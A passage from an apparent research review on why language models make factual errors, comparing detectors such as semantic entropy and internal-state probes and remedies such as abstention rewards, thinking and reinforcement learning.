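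Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The user samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability of each group and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney, New South Wales" 0.3, "Canberra" 0.1 and "Canberra, ACT" 0.1. As four separate answers, these have an entropy of 1.17. Grouped by meaning, Sydney has 0.8 and Canberra 0.2:

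−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

With two meanings, semantic entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the answers split evenly between them. If the model answered "Sydney" every time, the semantic entropy would be zero, even though the answer would be wrong.

Agreement between samples is a simpler measure of the same kind. In this example, on average, 80% of samples would name Sydney. Agreement also misses any error the model repeats consistently.

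Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models gave high percentages to wrong answers too, and gave percentages near zero almost only when they declined to answer, so the percentage added little information beyond the model's "I don't know". Models' reports that a word was on the tip of their tongue were no more informative.

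Finally, researchers can train a probe on the internal states behind answers that they have already marked as right or wrong.

The classification by stage suggests what these detectors might pick up, but every pattern has an obvious exception.

| Class | Pattern to expect in repeated answers | Why the pattern can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Many different guesses | The model may repeat one default answer or a stored falsehood |
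| Retrieval failure | The same as for a missing fact, until the wording changes | A new wording may also lead to a lucky guess |
| Selection failure | The right answer and a wrong one both recur | A strong competitor may win almost every time |
| Expression failure | One meaning in several forms or languages | The model may always choose the same wrong words |

### Sorting errors by repeated answers

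In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared error detectors on TriviaQA questions. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Detector | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer itself | 0.75 | 0.79 |
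| Model's probability that its response is true | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe worked best at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. But a probe at the end of the question reached 0.76 or 0.77 before the model had written anything, so much of the signal probably reflects how hard the question is for the model.

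Probes trained on one task often did better than chance on another, but rarely better than the model's token scores, which require no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia may therefore help with other factual questions, but Orgad and colleagues found no evidence of a single internal truth signal that works for every task.

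They also sorted questions by the pattern of 30 sampled answers and trained a probe to pick out each pattern from a single greedy answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models.

| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| It is right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
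| The right answer and a wrong one are about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| It gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that internal states hold detailed information about types of error. A simpler explanation is that the probes measure general uncertainty. A measure of uncertainty would easily pick out questions the model usually gets right and questions where it gives many different answers, since these lie at opposite ends of the scale. It would be less reliable at identifying the two patterns in between, as the probes were. One of those two, in which the model gives a wrong answer about as often as the right one, most resembles a selection failure.

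The patterns don't correspond to stages. A model may keep giving the same wrong answer because it learned a falsehood, because it never retrieves the right answer, or because it always ranks the same wrong answer above the right one.

### Telling ignorance from error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, came closer to separating errors by stage. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. If all six answers were wrong, they concluded that the model lacked the fact. If all six were right, they asked again with different text around the question, and counted a wrong answer as an error made despite having the fact.

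Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With mild prompt changes like this, the models failed on 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. When the prompt included three false answers to other questions, they failed on 11% to 24%.

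Six wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, since it might still recall the fact when given the source passage or a cue. The errors labelled as ignorance therefore probably include retrieval failures. Errors made despite knowledge could be failures of retrieval or selection, because changing the prompt can affect either step.

Simhi and colleagues then trained a probe to sort answers into three groups: correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. It was right about 50% of the time with the mild prompts and 60% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained false answers, compared with 33% for guessing. These scores do not show that the probe could distinguish all three groups, because a probe that perfectly separated known from unknown questions, but guessed whether the model had answered a known question correctly, would be right two-thirds of the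 time.

The trends were similar when a probe had to distinguish only the two kinds of error. Internal states at the moment of an error therefore seem to contain some information about whether the model normally answers the question correctly. Of the detectors discussed here, this one comes closest to identifying the stage, although its two labels do not match the stages exactly.

### Confident errors about known facts

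Models can be certain of an answer even when they fail to use a fact they have stored. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from errors about known facts. Between 9% and 43% of those errors fell on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, the measure and the dataset. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found a range of 10% to 40% with other prompts.

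The semantic entropy results need some caution because the formula printed in *HACK* averages −ln p over the groups without weighting each group by its probability. For the Sydney example, this gives (0.22 + 1.61)/2 = 0.92, which is higher than the 0.69 for an even split. If the researchers' code follows the formula as printed, a model that strongly prefers one answer can be rated less certain than one that is evenly divided. The two token measures do not have this problem, and they put the share of confident errors for the base Mistral model at about 18% to 42%. But they use only the first token, so a model that confidently writes "Adam" and then continues with the wrong surname would count as certain.

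Confident errors from two different prompts overlapped more than random sets of errors did. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the average overlap was 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of the same size. Instruction tuning seemed to raise confidence in wrong answers. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher, while about a fifth of the tuned version's errors had one of 0.9 or higher.

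Detectors based on certainty did well on errors overall but much worse on these confident ones. Probes lost less accuracy, and training them on a larger number of confident errors improved them by 1% to 5%.

Simhi and colleagues suggest that an uncertain error about a known fact is a retrieval failure. Uncertainty alone cannot establish this, because a model would also be uncertain if it retrieved two answers and scored them almost equally. High certainty doesn't identify the stage either. A model may be certain that Australia's capital is "Sydney" because it never retrieved "Canberra", or because it retrieved "Canberra" but scored it much lower.

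### Sorting errors by rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues asked each question again in different ways. They call an error a semantic illusion if at least one of these changes corrects it, and a confabulation if none does. If the model never gives the right answer but says at least once that it is unsure, they use a third label, expressed uncertainty. They separate these cases because they define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning one in which the model does not openly express uncertainty.

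The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah.

To assign the labels, the researchers combined 30 paraphrases of each question with several instructions and five decoding settings. They checked that the paraphrases did not give away the answer. On average, rewording a question hardly changed the probability of the right answer, for both illusions and confabulations. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, which agreed with those from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. Testing more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit.

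When an error is a semantic illusion, the model usually answers wrongly in most wordings. For the typical one, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly on 17% of the 30 paraphrases, and Llama 3.1 8B on 13%. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses. With 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings, a model gets 450 chances, and one success is enough. If it guessed correctly 1% of the time and every attempt were independent, it would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The true figure is lower because many of the attempts are nearly identical, but a single success is still weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

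### How well do existing methods handle each type?

Kim and colleagues applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors to these two models, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the errors under two sets of instructions, one that asked only for an answer and one that also invited the model to say "I don't know". The table shows the share of errors of each type and the average results for the seven methods that rely on uncertainty.

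| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No invitation to say "I don't know"** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

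The methods corrected far more illusions than confabulations, but the difference in detection is much less certain. Without the invitation, these seven methods missed confabulations and illusions about equally often, although all 14 methods together detected 6% fewer confabulations. With the invitation, they missed half the confabulations, but only 4% of errors were still labelled confabulations, and miss rates varied widely between methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points).

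The methods also gave their highest average suspicion scores to expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because their definition of hallucination excludes such cases. But the label is based on the model's responses under all the conditions, while the methods were given only the original question. Expressed uncertainty made up 2% of errors without the invitation and 32% with it. For most of that 32%, the model had therefore probably given a confident wrong answer to the original question, which a detector should flag.

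Different signals seemed to work best for different types. Methods that use the model's own words were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that compare the meanings of several answers corrected the most illusions. Among the uncertainty methods, those that use the model's internal states were best at detecting confabulations. Each group contains only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

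### Is the rephrasing test circular?

Semantic illusions are defined as errors that some change of wording, instruction or decoding can correct. Methods that change the prompt or the decoding should therefore correct more of them than of confabulations, which many such changes have already failed to correct. This difference could follow from the definitions even if both types of error had the same cause.

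Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were never given the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that do not use paraphrasing. This rules out leakage between the labelling and the evaluation, but it does not remove the dependence, because an answer that varies between attempts is more likely to be correct on any further attempt. Asking again with one of the 30 paraphrases would correct about 13% to 17% of typical illusions and, by definition, no confabulations. A fair comparison would subtract the gain from the same number of plain retries, as Xia and colleagues did when they tested first-letter cues.

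Methods that bring in outside knowledge are a better test, because supplying documents is not one of the labelling conditions. They corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, far more than the other methods, but still a smaller share than they corrected among illusions. The labels therefore predict results beyond the test that produced them. They may reflect how close the model already was to the right answer, which could be a matter of degree rather than a difference in kind.

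The same objection applies to Simhi's experiments. In the 2024 study, a prompt asking for factual and precise answers corrected 9% to 51% of errors despite knowledge, but only about 1% to 3% of errors from ignorance. The researchers had produced the errors despite knowledge by changing the prompt, so we could expect another change to reverse some of them. *HACK* instead added a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards the average state for correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. This is a stronger test because it leaves the prompt unchanged. However, for the errors despite knowledge, the model already gave the right answer reliably in another format, so it probably needed a smaller push.

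### What the text alone gives away

Researchers also disagree about what a confabulation is. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that persists when the question is rephrased. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, uses it for invented entities, mechanisms or concepts, and calls a wrong detail about something real a "factual error". If a model answers "Sydney" however the question is worded, it has confabulated by Kim's definition but made a factual error by Marín's. Marín would count an invented institution as a confabulation even if it disappeared when the user rephrased the question, whereas Kim would call that a semantic illusion.

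Marín's detector works on the text of the question and answer. A separate embedding model turns each of them into a vector of length 1, and the detector takes the direction from the question to the answer. It then compares this direction with the average for a set of verified answers:

Γ = δ · μ

Here δ is the direction for the new answer and μ is the average direction, both scaled to length 1. A low Γ means the answer departs from the question in an unusual direction.

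Marín wrote 142 invented answers about finance, medicine and law as clear examples of the type. On these, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.958 and lost only 3.8% when applied to a new subject. On errors written by language models, its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.99 within one kind of data but fell to about 0.5, or chance, on another. The directions that marked a good answer in the two datasets were almost unrelated, so the detector had apparently learned features of each dataset instead of a general sign of error.

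On TruthfulQA, the detector did little better than chance at catching wrong details, scoring 0.535 on questions not used for calibration. A classifier trained directly on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the benchmark's true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Marín concludes that such methods cannot detect wrong details in principle, because embeddings reflect which words occur together rather than what is true. One benchmark with a style problem cannot establish so general a claim. But "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible answers to the same question, and neither word shows how the model arrived at it.

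### Signals for familiar names

Some internal signals depend on whether the model recognizes the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders to split the internal state into simpler features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

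In the middle layers, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. For example, a "known" feature was active for "Michael Jordan", while an "unknown" feature was active for the misspelled "Michael Joordan". This pattern held across all four types of entity. The "unknown" features also responded more often to the titles of songs released after the models' training.

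The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. In one case, the model stopped declining a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown and invented an answer. The changes were large, about twice the size of the model's internal state, but changing randomly chosen features did not have the same effect.

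The features also affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the subject in the heads that extract its attributes, while strengthening the "known" feature increased it. If the "unknown" feature is active for a subject the model does know, it could therefore contribute to a retrieval failure, though they did not show that errors arise this way when the features are not artificially changed.

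*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar entities and determines whether the model answers or says that it does not know. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* summarizes the finding: the model declines by default, and features for known entities suppress this response. When a name seems familiar, these features may suppress the refusal even if the model has not stored the requested fact. The model then gives its most plausible guess, which may be false. Anthropic's paper reports that such "misfires" can cause hallucinations.

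This mechanism explains how an error from a missing fact can get past the model's own safeguard. It is less useful for errors about well-known subjects. In *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked about it in Arabic. A signal that the tower is familiar would be correct but would not warn of the error, because a model can recognize a subject without recalling a particular fact about it.

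Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error just before the chat model Gemma 2B began its answer. One feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activated on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It seems to represent uncertainty in general rather than a specific reason for it.

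### Does any detector identify the stage?

None of these detectors identifies the stage at which an error arose. The closest predict how a model behaves when researchers ask the question again, but failures at different stages can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and each answers "Sydney" in 19 samples out of 20. One has never stored the capital and gives the country's best-known city instead. The other retrieves "Canberra" but gives it a final probability of only 0.05. Both have low semantic entropy, high agreement between samples and probably high stated confidence. A probe might flag both answers, but its score would not show which model had retrieved the right one. Researchers could look for "Canberra" in the internal states and test whether it affects the output, but they would already need to know the right answer.

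The warning signs of expression failures are the least studied. None of these experiments separated expression failures from other errors. One possible clue is high token entropy with low semantic entropy, which occurs when a model's answers vary in wording but agree in meaning. Correct answers often show the same pattern, so it isn't enough to identify an error.

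## Do errors from different stages need different remedies?

Errors that arise at different stages might need different remedies. A model that has never stored Australia's capital has to learn it, look it up or decline to answer, while one that has stored "Canberra" but writes "Sydney" should only have to make better use of what it has stored. In an early version of this prediction, *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) said that errors on facts a model does not know call for outside knowledge or more training, and errors on facts it does know call for changes to its internal state. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* likewise assigns missing facts to pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and failures of recall to post-training, the later stages that shape how a model answers.

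Researchers often choose a remedy without checking which kind of error they have. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that about 15% of 91 papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting would correct the error.

### Why models guess when they lack a fact

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model guesses instead of admitting that it does not know. They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood. Their explanation starts with pretraining, which teaches a model to match the distribution of its training text. They compare producing a valid answer with an easier task, telling valid answers from errors, and use the model for that task by counting an answer as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. They then prove that

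error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the answers are valid and half are random errors. The next term is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of possible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold.

If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the other 364, so it misclassifies half the test answers. There are two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and 364 errors. The error rate is therefore at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or over 99% for a well-calibrated model. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but if the training text normally states a date, its replies would no longer match that text and δ would be large.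 Pretraining discourages a large δ, because a model with one could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are like this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next example will be one not yet seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to make this estimate, and a model could still memorize them. The theorem is about facts missing from the data, so it doesn't explain why a model fails to recall a fact it has stored.

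Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, any guess is at least as good as declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

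p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.75, a mistake costs three points. (The paper prints two, which does not fit its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer would expect to lose 0.6 points by giving it, so it should decline. In the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call tests that announce their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

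Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule depends on how likely an answer is to be right, not on why it might be wrong. A model should therefore decline in the same way whether it never stored a fact or merely cannot recall it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to errors, a failure to retrieve the fact and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them in experiments.

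### Training a model to decline

Several groups have built such incentives into training. They use reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. *TIAR* (2026) argues that rewards with only two values, for right and wrong, encourage guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

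*TruthRL* also tested a reward that depended on what the model seemed to know. On questions judged beyond its knowledge, the model earned 1 for declining to answer and −1 for any other response. The simpler reward generally worked better. This counts against sorting questions before training, although a poor method of judging what the model knows could produce the same result.

The size of the reward for declining matters too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Higher rewards can make a model decline too often, a problem that *KARL* (2026) reports in earlier methods. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward to each question. Declining earns roughly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model answered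 the question correctly before this training. When *p* is 0.8, declining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. The method also deducts points when the model declines too many questions in a batch.

Declining to answer prevents a false statement whatever its cause, but it also gives up answers the model might have recalled with help. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, there were facts Gemini 3 Pro did not know even with thinking. If it declined to answer about all of them, about seven in eight refusals would concern facts it had stored, according to the study's test.

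### Teaching new facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is one way to try to supply missing facts, but in 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that it can also make a model fail questions it used to answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They called a fact known if a model answered correctly on all of several prompts, and unknown if it never did. They then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts.

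Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the answer format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed high.

The results depended heavily on which parts of the model the training updated. When training updated only the attention components, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and still answered 93% of the test questions. When training updated only the MLPs, the model learned 94% of the unknown facts but answered 78% of the test questions, almost the same as after ordinary training.

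They could avoid most of the damage by penalizing the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself:

loss = loss on the new examples + λ × difference from the earlier copy's output probabilities

With this penalty, accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the responses worse.

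The damage seems to occur because new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, not because the model runs short of storage space. When Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about things with realistic names, the damage grew quickly with the number of facts. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, for example, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random identifiers instead of names, there was almost no damage even with a million facts.

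Kaplan and colleagues call this forgetting, but a model that answers wrongly may still store the old fact. *Knowing but Not Saying* found that a fine-tuned model got worse at producing answers but recognized them about as well as before, which suggests that fine-tuning had harmed retrieval or selection. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which learning new facts made the answers to those facts more probable even in unrelated contexts, which points to selection. A remedy for missing facts may therefore cause selection failures elsewhere.

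Stating a fact in many ways during pretraining may make it easier to retrieve later. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. Models that saw only one version of each biography could reproduce it, but mostly failed to answer questions about people not covered by the questions in their training. Rewording the biographies and reordering their sentences largely solved the problem. This is good evidence that a model can store a fact without being able to use it to answer questions, though real training text is far less uniform. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests, but does not test, a similar remedy for ordinary models, which is to supplement the pretraining text with question-and-answer pairs that the model itself generates.

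### How thinking helps a model recall

Thinking is the best-studied remedy for retrieval failures. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without thinking. They used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, so the gain probably comes mainly from recall.

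They propose two explanations. One is that generating extra tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens mean. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with about 28% and 57% for normal thinking. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from switching the model into thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

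The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave it the rest with thinking turned off. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could when given the list of earlier kings it had produced. Filler text of similar length did not help in that case, and overall it helped less than the facts did.

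These experiments fit retrieval failures well because all the added material came from the model itself. They do not show that each recovered answer was a stored fact, since a list of related facts can also help the model guess better. The relative importance of the two explanations may also depend on the measure. Filler alone produced most of the gain on a single attempt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain over many attempts to related facts.

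A model can also recall related facts incorrectly, and its final answers are less often right when it does. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce more errors of both kinds. The effect was much smaller when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The fitted lines relating the two success rates had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Random variation could explain part of this smaller effect, because some rates came from as few as ten attempts, and noise in those rates flattens a fitted line. The study also did not insert false facts to see whether they changed the answer,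 so the harm is plausible but not firmly established.

Keeping only the attempts that mentioned facts and got all of them right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But the researchers checked those facts with web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly.

### Training recall by reinforcement learning

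Training can also improve how a model thinks about factual questions. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that a model might recall that Canberra is Australia's capital by thinking through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions without scoring the thinking itself. An exact answer earned 1 point, an answer that contained the right one earned 0.5, and they deducted 0.1 for faulty formatting.

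| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

These figures count a response as correct if the final answer extracted from it contains an accepted answer. The gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, mostly because the model learned to answer in the expected form. Gains on the other sets were smaller than on TriviaQA, so part of the improvement was specific to the style or subjects of the training questions.

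The model did not clearly learn to search its memory the way Ma and Hewitt had imagined. Its thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and where training corrected an error, the right answer often just appeared earlier.

This kind of training may work even without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer directly, rewarding only right answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 13 to 14 points for the other two models. Ordinary fine-tuning on right answers changed accuracy much less, and Llama's fell slightly to 29.5%.

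The paper's check of its grader suggests the measured gains are too high. The grader was another language model. In a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with human graders on 89% of those from before training and 95% of those from after. It never accepted an answer the humans rejected, so every disagreement was over a right answer it had marked wrong. If the sample is typical, about 6 points of the apparent gain came from the later answers being easier to grade. The average gain on the three benchmarks that improved was about 10 points.

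### Does the same training repair selection failures?

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. These samples allow a rough comparison between errors where the right answer came up fairly often and errors where it hardly ever did. On Natural Questions, training corrected the following shares of errors.

| Right answers among 128 samples before training | Errors corrected |
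|---|---|
| None | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

In the bottom row, greedy decoding produced a wrong answer even though the right one made up at least half the samples. This can happen when a right answer has several spellings, or when the most likely first token leads to a wrong name. Choosing the most common answer should correct many such errors. But when Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers to each question, overall accuracy barely rose, presumably because in most errors the most common answer is also wrong.

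Reinforcement learning probably repairs selection failures, because it corrected errors in which the right answer had appeared in some of the samples, a behavioural sign of selection failure. It also corrected some errors in which the right answer had never appeared, and these may have been retrieval failures. Some of those corrections could be lucky guesses, and any further training would change some answers by chance. A control model trained on random rewards would show how many answers change by chance.

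With 256 samples, the untrained models reached nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Training therefore mostly made rare right answers more likely. The most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. Training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for questions it usually answered correctly. During training, the model occasionally produced a right answer, and the reward then made such answers more common.

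The same training failed on SimpleQA, where the models began at 4% to 5%. Missing facts would explain this, but so would too few correct answers to reward. Ma and Hewitt's result is more informative, since their model had plenty of successes on TriviaQA and still gained little on SimpleQA. Even so, it doesn't show that the facts were missing, because Gekhman and colleagues' models recovered many SimpleQA-Verified answers by thinking.

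Remedies aimed at the final choice have had modest effects. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments, for example, grouping different spellings of the same answer corrected only a few per cent of the wrong first tokens.

### Training for consistency across languages

If a model reaches the right answer but fails to express it in the required language, training it on the same fact in several languages might help. Von Rad and colleagues tested this in *PolyFact*, using multiple-choice questions about 58,807 facts in 12 languages. They trained OLMo-2 7B, which learned mainly from English, and Qwen2.5 7B, which is more multilingual.

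They compared four training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the right answer in each language separately. DCO brings the model's probabilities for the answers closer together across languages. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages. Their own reinforcement learning method gives 1 point for each language with a right answer, deducts 0.5 for each response that is not one of the options, and adds 1 point if all twelve answers are right. It scores the twelve languages together so that facts with inconsistent answers have the most influence on training.

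The next table shows accuracy when the models had to write their own answers, without options to choose from. In each pair, the first number is for languages used in training and the second is for ten other languages. All rows but the first show changes in percentage points.

| Training | OLMo-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 24.6% / 13.3% | 47.7% / 35.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 / −0.3 | +2.8 / +4.1 |
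| DCO | +6.3 / +4.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 / +8.9 | +5.6 / +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +8.4 / +5.9 | +9.4 / +8.2 |

The best method differs between the two models. English is a good standard for OLMo-2, which is far stronger in English than in other languages, but it is less useful for Qwen2.5.

Better translation of retrieved answers cannot explain all of the gain. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-2's accuracy in English rose by 17% from 62.9%, or nearly 11 percentage points, although English questions require no translation. In Chinese it rose by only 5.4 points, from 9.8% to 15.2%. Von Rad and colleagues write that training narrowed the spread between languages, which is true of the ratios, but the gap between English and Chinese grew in percentage points. The model may have become better at retrieving facts or at answering in the expected format, as well as at translating.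 The share of multiple-choice facts that it answered correctly in all twelve languages barely changed, from 1.7% to 1.9%.

The layer analysis gives some support to the translation account. In a Spanish example, the original model ranked "London" highly in its later layers but did not produce "Londres". After reinforcement learning, the Spanish form rose earlier and overtook the English one. A Chinese example showed a similar change, but two examples are too few to tell how often it happened. Von Rad and colleagues also identified the 1% of MLP units whose activity was most specific to one language. The number assigned to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while most other languages lost units. This does not look like a simple move to representations shared by all languages, and they say that the analysis is only correlational.

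Training on more text in many languages was not a good substitute. Before some of the post-training runs, the researchers trained both models on 235.5 million tokens of translated material, mostly talks. In the languages used for training, this lowered accuracy on written answers by 7.5 points for OLMo-2 and 8.8 for Qwen2.5. OLMo-2's multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same, so the extra training probably harmed its ability to produce answers more than its stored knowledge.

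### Does any remedy repair only one class?

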